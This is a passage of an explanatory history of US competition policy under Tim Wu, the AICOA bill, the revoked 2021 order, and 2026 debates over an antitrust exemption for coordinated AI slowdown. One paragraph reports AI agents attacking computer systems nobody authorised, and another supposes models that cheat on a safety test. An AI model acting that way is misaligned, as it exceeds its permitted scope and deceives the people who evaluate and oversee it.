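The draft banned ten kinds of conduct. For three of them (favoring the platform's own products, limiting other businesses' ability to compete with those products, and applying terms of service unequally), the government had to prove material harm to competition. For the other seven, the platform had to prove there was no such harm or offer another defense, such as protecting privacy.

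If a marketplace gave good placement only to sellers who paid to use its warehouses, the government in an ordinary antitrust case would have to define a market, prove that the company had power in it and show that the practice hurt competition. Under AICOA, the government would need to prove only that the platform was covered and had imposed the condition, and the company would then have to justify it. This shift in the burden of proof went well beyond existing law and would have mattered more than the list of banned practices.

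Critics called the size thresholds arbitrary, while supporters considered them reasonable signs of a gatekeeper's power. Sykes pointed out that "critical trading partner" does not come from antitrust case law, so judges would have had to define it. He thought Congress might be trying to avoid the stricter parts of the doctrine on market power, including the American Express decision, which Wu had criticized in 2020. Fiona Scott Morton, one of Wu's co-authors on the plan for a White House competition office, led a group of supporters who argued that the bill would significantly strengthen the antitrust laws.

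The House Judiciary Committee approved its version of the bill by 24 votes to 20 in June 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Klobuchar-Grassley bill in January 2022, with six Republicans voting against it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The bill went on the Senate's calendar on March 2, 2022, the last action ProPublica lists. In August, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's office said he planned to hold a vote. He never held one, and the bill died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023.

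The technology industry campaigned hard against the bill, which also faced a difficult vote count in the Senate. Democrats held 50 seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so at least ten Republicans had to join them. Only five Republicans had supported the bill in committee. Some Democrats also worried that federal or state enforcers could use the bill against platforms that removed hateful posts, and asked for an exception. Some Republicans liked the bill partly because it might limit such removals, so an exception could have lost their votes.

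Some advocates also blamed the White House for pushing too weakly. Wu told McCabe that the failure was "disappointing" but said, "We repeatedly and unconditionally voiced support for a bipartisan bill of that nature." That defense is fairly narrow, since voicing support takes much less effort than finding votes. In the 2021 order, Biden endorsed legislation on drug prices and a public health insurance option but no technology bill, even though the House committee had approved AICOA two weeks earlier. At the Stigler Center, Wu cited an appeal from Biden, but that was a Wall Street Journal article published in January 2023, after the bill had died.

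The critics are probably right that AICOA was a low priority for Biden. It's less clear that more pressure would have worked. A president cannot schedule a Senate vote, and a louder campaign by a Democratic president might have made it harder to find five more Republicans.

Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in 2023, but the Judiciary Committee did not take it up. Grassley, who now chairs the committee, introduced a new version with her in June 2026. It covers platforms whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue and which reach at least 34 percent of the relevant US users or households, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. It also denies enforcers the power to "dictate AI development". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil liberties group that supports the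 bill, found the new version significantly revised and generally improved.

The industry's objections have changed less than the bill has. Josh Withrow, in R Street Institute's *Mornings with Brian Haldane* (2026), argued that the bill could stop Google from putting its maps in search results, and that similar rules in Europe had delayed some AI features there. He also noted that senators first drafted it before the boom in generative AI. That timing is a weak objection to the ban on self-preferencing, since a company can favor its own chatbot as easily as its own maps. It is a stronger objection to the size test, which probably leaves out the younger AI companies, however many people use their products.

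### Privacy legislation

When Columbia Law School asked Wu about his regrets, he said Congress had missed "a golden opportunity" to pass a comprehensive privacy law. He also regretted the failure to protect children's privacy. He estimated that 70 or 80 percent of Americans wanted a comprehensive law and at least 90 percent wanted protection for children. He said he had arrived a little cynical about Congress and left ten times more cynical.

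In July 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill then stalled, largely because it would have overridden stronger state laws, above all California's. Senators also disagreed about when people should be able to sue companies themselves. Wu's anger is understandable, but these disputes were the main obstacle, and a poll showing that most people want privacy does not settle them.

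### Stagnant markets and railroads

An audience member at the Stigler Center in April 2023 questioned whether the technology bills were aimed at the right industry. Regulators usually target markets with little innovation, fixed market shares and no new entry, the questioner said, and "Big Tech flunks every single one of those tests." The questioner said the sector was growing three to four times as fast as the old economy, and asked why so much effort went into Amazon and not Walmart, given that Walmart was just as big.

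Wu replied that the Council had tried to widen the conversation beyond technology, to neglected markets such as agriculture and broadband. But he thought platforms deserved special attention because so many other businesses, especially small ones, sell through them, so a small problem on a platform can spread across the economy. He compared the question to asking in the nineteenth century why people focused so much on railroads when they were much smaller than all the other industries, and answered, "Because they're the input into everything else."

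The questioner was describing a whole sector, but antitrust cases concern particular markets, and those markets have developed differently. Google kept around 90 percent of US searches for more than a decade, and in 2024 a federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Facebook's position was less secure, and in 2025 another judge ruled that its parent company, Meta, did not have a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok had become a serious competitor.

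By 2026 opponents of AICOA could also point to AI. Reason's *This bipartisan Senate bill would make your Google search results less useful* (2026) describes AI as upending search. *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, disputes the House's 2020 finding that the platforms were entrenched. Chatbots are probably the best evidence yet for the questioner's side, because they gave people a new way to look things up that few had expected a few years before. But on phones, most users still get them through Apple's and Google's app stores, the kind of dependence Wu had in mind.

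Wu's comparison shows why a problem on a platform would matter, but it doesn't show that one exists. It also exaggerates how trapped sellers are. A farmer in a town with one railroad had no other practical way to ship grain, whereas a seller can list the same product on Amazon, Walmart's site and its own site. The seller's freedom still depends on how many customers shop elsewhere.

Railroads are also an awkward precedent because their regulation expanded. Congress began in 1887 by banning discrimination among shippers, much as AICOA would ban discrimination among sellers. The commission that enforced the ban later controlled freight prices, one of the regulatory failures that Wilson had cited. AICOA sets no prices, so its supporters could fairly answer that they want only the ban on discrimination.

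### The departure

Reports that Wu would leave appeared in August 2022, when senators were still waiting for a vote on AICOA. Bloomberg News' *Biden Adviser Tim Wu to Leave After Shaping Antitrust Policy* (2022) cited unnamed people who expected him to return to Columbia within months. The White House confirmed his departure on December 30. The bill expired on January 3, 2023, and Wu's last day was January 4, according to the Washington Examiner's *Leading antitrust adviser Tim Wu to depart White House*.

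Wu gave family reasons for leaving. He had been commuting from New York and spending long periods away from his young children. "There's a time where the burden on family is ..." he told McCabe. There is no good evidence that he resigned over AICOA or fell out with his colleagues. He said he was perhaps proudest of having "reestablished a presidential role in competition policy and economic structure".

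When Wu left in January 2023, the White House split his job, which had covered both technology and competition policy. Hannah Garden-Monheit, who had worked on the 2021 order, took over competition policy. Elizabeth Kelly, who had been working on digital assets at the NEC and later became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, took over technology. Bharat Ramamurti continued to supervise both areas, but nobody below him was responsible for both.

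The American Economic Liberties Project's *Tim Wu's White House Tenure Marks Historic Antimonopoly Shift* (2022) credits him with work on privacy, mergers and the right to repair, as well as the order's better-known projects. The group was an ally congratulating him, so its list is generous. The list also does not separate his work from his colleagues'.

Four months later, Appelbaum asked Wu what the administration still had to do. Wu listed the technology bills, permanent staff for the Council, and more judges with antitrust experience. He also wanted more competition specialists inside other agencies, like Andy Green at the Agriculture Department and Jen Howard at Transportation. The FTC and the Justice Department still had to finish their new merger guidelines, which they did that December.

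Health care was also on his list, and he seemed least sure what to do about it. He said his colleagues had been working on hidden fees in other industries and then found that in health care "we don't even have the price to begin with". He wished more outsiders would bring the White House ideas for rules, as lawyers routinely bring ideas for cases to the enforcers. He thought good proposals were scarce because writing one takes economic and legal skill and close knowledge of an industry.

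## The order's fate and US competition policy on AI, 2023 to December 2026

The White House published the 2021 order sixteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the text never mentions AI. The closest passage, in section 5(m)(iii), is about delivery drones and other new kinds of aircraft. Biden saw a "danger of early monopolization" in these markets, which barely existed, and told the Transportation Department to help new companies enter them while keeping the aircraft safe. Two years later he gave much the same instruction for AI.

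### The competition section of the 2023 AI order

Biden signed the AI order on October 30, 2023. Most of it concerns safety, security and the government's own use of AI. In section 5.3, he told the head of every agency developing AI policy to promote competition, including by "addressing risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs". For AI, these inputs are mainly advanced chips, cloud computing, data and skilled engineers. A company that controls one of them can overcharge rivals for it or refuse to supply them.

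Biden could again only encourage the FTC, this time to consider "as it deems appropriate" whether to use its powers, including rulemaking. He had more control over chips, because Congress had just given the Commerce Department money for the semiconductor industry. The department had to open its new research center to startups and make equipment, data and designs available to them where the law allowed. Other parts were tiny, such as an instruction to the Small Business Administration to prioritize up to $2 million in prize money for programs that help small firms with AI.

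The FTC never proposed a rule on competition in AI, and Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Most of the evidence that section 5.3 continues the 2021 order is that the two resemble each other. Section 5.3 does not cite the earlier order. Antitrust lawyers of every school worry about control of inputs, and presidents normally address independent agencies by "encouraging" them, as Obama did in 2016.

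The better evidence is the role of Elizabeth Kelly, Wu's successor on technology, who directly links his old post to section 5.3. When the Commerce Department put her in charge of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it called her a driving force behind the domestic parts of the AI order and specifically mentioned her work on competition. This doesn't show that she took the section's wording from Wu.

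The institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to new models before release. Each company dealt with the government separately, so the arrangement raised few antitrust problems. Kelly left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Hannah Garden-Monheit, Wu's successor on competition, moved to the FTC and ran its Office of Policy Planning under Khan.

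### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC investigated AI companies more than it made rules for them. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which doesn't require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. It wanted to know what the big cloud companies were getting in return for the billions they were investing in AI developers. Staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

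Their report came out on January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. The cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be the exclusive partner. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's own cloud services, so much of the money went back to where it came from. Staff saw three risks:

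- Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers.
- The AI companies might find it costly to switch to another cloud.
- The cloud companies might learn technical and business secrets that their competitors could not see.

These were possible harms, and staff did not measure whether prices had risen or whether anyone had failed to enter the market. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported publishing the report but dissented from part of it.

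Later events have partly eased the worry about switching. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and within days OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But the circular spending grew that November, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

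### The merger guidelines

The order's most durable contribution to AI policy may be the new merger guidelines it led to, though they are hardly about AI. In section 5(c), Biden encouraged the Attorney General and the FTC chair to review their guidelines, which explain how the two enforcers decide whether to challenge a deal. Khan and Kanter issued the new ones in December 2023, lowering the level of concentration at which the enforcers presume that a merger is illegal. They also added a presumption against deals that leave one company with more than 30 percent of a market, unless the deal barely increases its share.

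Several other guidelines matter more for AI. One covers acquisitions that entrench a dominant company, including by removing a nascent threat, and is close to what Wu had asked Congress to add to the Clayton Act. Another covers deals that give a company control over something its rivals need. A third covers minority stakes, the form that the cloud companies' investments took. But Wu wanted a statute, because courts can ignore guidelines and enforcers who dislike them can replace them.

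Ferguson had that chance when Trump made him FTC chair. In February 2025 he told his staff that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. He reasoned that businesses and courts need stability, and that guidelines lose credibility if every new administration rewrites them. When Trump revoked the order six months later, the guidelines stayed in effect because the enforcers had issued them in their own names.

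### The revocation

The White House's *Executive Order 14337* (2025), which Trump signed on August 13, revokes the 2021 order in one sentence and gives no reasons.

Axios' *trump admin turns tide on antitrust* (2025) quoted Abigail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that the Trump administration's approach to antitrust was about "empowering the American people in the free markets", in contrast to letting regulators and bureaucrats "prescribe outcomes". Her criticism fits some of the order's tasks, such as the near-total ban on non-competes that the FTC went on to write. It does not fit the hearing-aid rule well, because that rule removed a restriction and left companies to set their own prices. Biden had also told agencies to repeal regulations that kept newcomers out.

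Trump had kept the idea of a whole-of-government competition policy, but applied it only to the government's own rules. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to work with the FTC and the Attorney General to find regulations that reduce competition, so that the government could rescind or change them.

The revocation had less practical effect than the headlines suggested. The Competition Council lost its legal basis, and cabinet secretaries no longer had to prepare for meetings with the president on competition. Agencies lost whatever incentive the order still gave them to finish its remaining tasks. But the revocation didn't change the antitrust laws, the nine industry statutes in section 2 of the order, or the rules that agencies had already adopted. To repeal one of those rules, an agency has to go through rulemaking again.

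The change of administration also mattered less for AI than some lawyers expected. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* assumed that Trump's officials would not pursue the priorities in Biden's two orders. Yet in September 2025, a month after the revocation, Godoy reported for Reuters that Slater considered AI conduct that "forecloses access to key inputs and distribution channels" a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry. That position would have fit in section 5.3 of Biden's AI order. The following spring, after Slater had left office, the FTC was still "very carefully monitoring" AI inputs, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026).

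### AI in the Google cases

The most important decision on competition in AI so far came in the Justice Department's case against Google over search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended effects on a fast-changing industry.

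In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", since chatbots were giving Google the first serious competition it had faced in years. He worried that Google would repeat its strategy with AI, so he banned exclusive contracts for its Gemini assistant as well as for search. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. He let Google keep paying for default placement. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

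The court thus treated AI both as a reason for leniency and as something to protect. Its reading of the market in 2025 is hard to fault, but it relied on a forecast, and Google itself has one of the strongest AI models. In September 2026, a different judge also rejected a breakup in the advertising case.

### Wu's later views on AI

Wu assessed the 2023 AI order a week after Biden signed it, in the New York Times essay *In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little*. He credited the White House with trying not to repeat the government's failure to regulate social media. But he thought it should focus on harms that had already appeared, such as deepfakes and impersonation, and be wary of regulating hypothetical ones.

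Wu's 2025 book, *The Age of Extraction*, is about platforms in general. He argues that they have become extremely good at taking money, data and attention from the people and businesses that depend on them. He fears that platforms and AI together could marginalize whole industries and widen the gap between rich and poor. He is extending the argument he made about railroads in 2023 to AI, a new input that everyone else may have to buy.

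Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the NEC, where Wu had worked, sees the AI market very differently from Wu. At an antitrust event in March 2026 he said, without mentioning Wu, that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted at least five leading AI developers, whose models overtook one another almost weekly, and thought enforcers should be wary of intervening.

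Baasch is right about the models, since a monopolist would have little reason to release improvements at that pace. But he was counting developers, and the FTC's study concerned their suppliers. Several developers can compete fiercely while all of them depend on a few cloud companies and chipmakers, some of which also sell models. Wu's theory predicts trouble among suppliers first, so rapid progress in models doesn't refute it.

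### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Six months after Baasch spoke, the heads of several of those companies said the race had become too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He was alarmed that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He acknowledged that some forms of agreement between companies were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

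The legal difficulty is the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications, and apply the rule of reason to most others. A lab that discovers its models cheat on a safety test and warns other labs runs little legal risk. But if four labs agree not to release a better model before June, a judge might treat the agreement like a cartel's limit on output, because the labs would have stopped competing on quality until then.

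In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without a trial, so the case left no ruling on how to judge such agreements, but it is a reminder that companies can agree to slow safety technology as well.

**The case for an exemption.** A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. A Lawfare article arguing for legal clarity quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same. If the developer means that, the obstacle is coordination, and a law that punishes coordination makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Legal uncertainty can also discourage lawful cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damages. Another Lawfare article proposed statutory safe harbors and,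 failing those, official guidance stating that enforcers would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Reports differ on how broad a waiver was requested. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad waiver that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The narrow waiver is much easier to defend than the broad one.

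Ferguson was the first senior official to respond. Speaking for himself and naming no company, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out newcomers while the exemption let the incumbents stop competing. His argument depends on the combination, because without rules that bind everyone, a slowdown among the leaders would help outsiders catch up.

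Critics of corporate power were just as hostile. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse.

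On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, giving paying customers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explained that the plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which rivals slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

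The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably to the essay on the day it appeared. Stan recounts that Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and that his policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Praise for a competitor's essay is not a contract, and although the weeks of joint work are stronger evidence, they don't show whether the companies agreed on a pace or only discussed safety tests.

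As a compromise, many antitrust lawyers would leave the statute alone and have the enforcers issue guidance on it. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

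Another panelist, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision, doubted that the law allows judges to trade competition for safety. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. An AI company would therefore have to argue that its agreement improves competition, perhaps by making products that customers can trust. That argument would be awkward to make if the agreement was to improve products more slowly.

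Official guidance was scarce when the dispute began. In December 2024, Khan's FTC and Kanter's Antitrust Division had withdrawn the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies requested comments in February 2026 as they considered a replacement, and Abbott responded with *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, told Semafor that he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

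Even under the panel's compromise, guidance would leave the companies open to private lawsuits. The Justice Department can promise not to sue over a plan, but it cannot make that promise for private plaintiffs, who brought the case the companies now face. Only Congress can give the companies full protection.

It is unclear which side Wu's ideas support. Under his competitive process standard, a joint slowdown looks like suppression of competition. But the standard allows justifications, and his 2020 letter to Congress does not settle whether preventing a catastrophe could be one. This is an inference from his general theory, not a position he has taken on the exemption.

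The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29 Trump gathered the industry's leaders to announce an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the limits, companies would be obeying a statute and would have much less to agree on among themselves. That would answer Karpf's objection to self-policing and resolve most of the antitrust problem. It would not satisfy Ferguson, who fears that the rules themselves will protect the companies asking for them.
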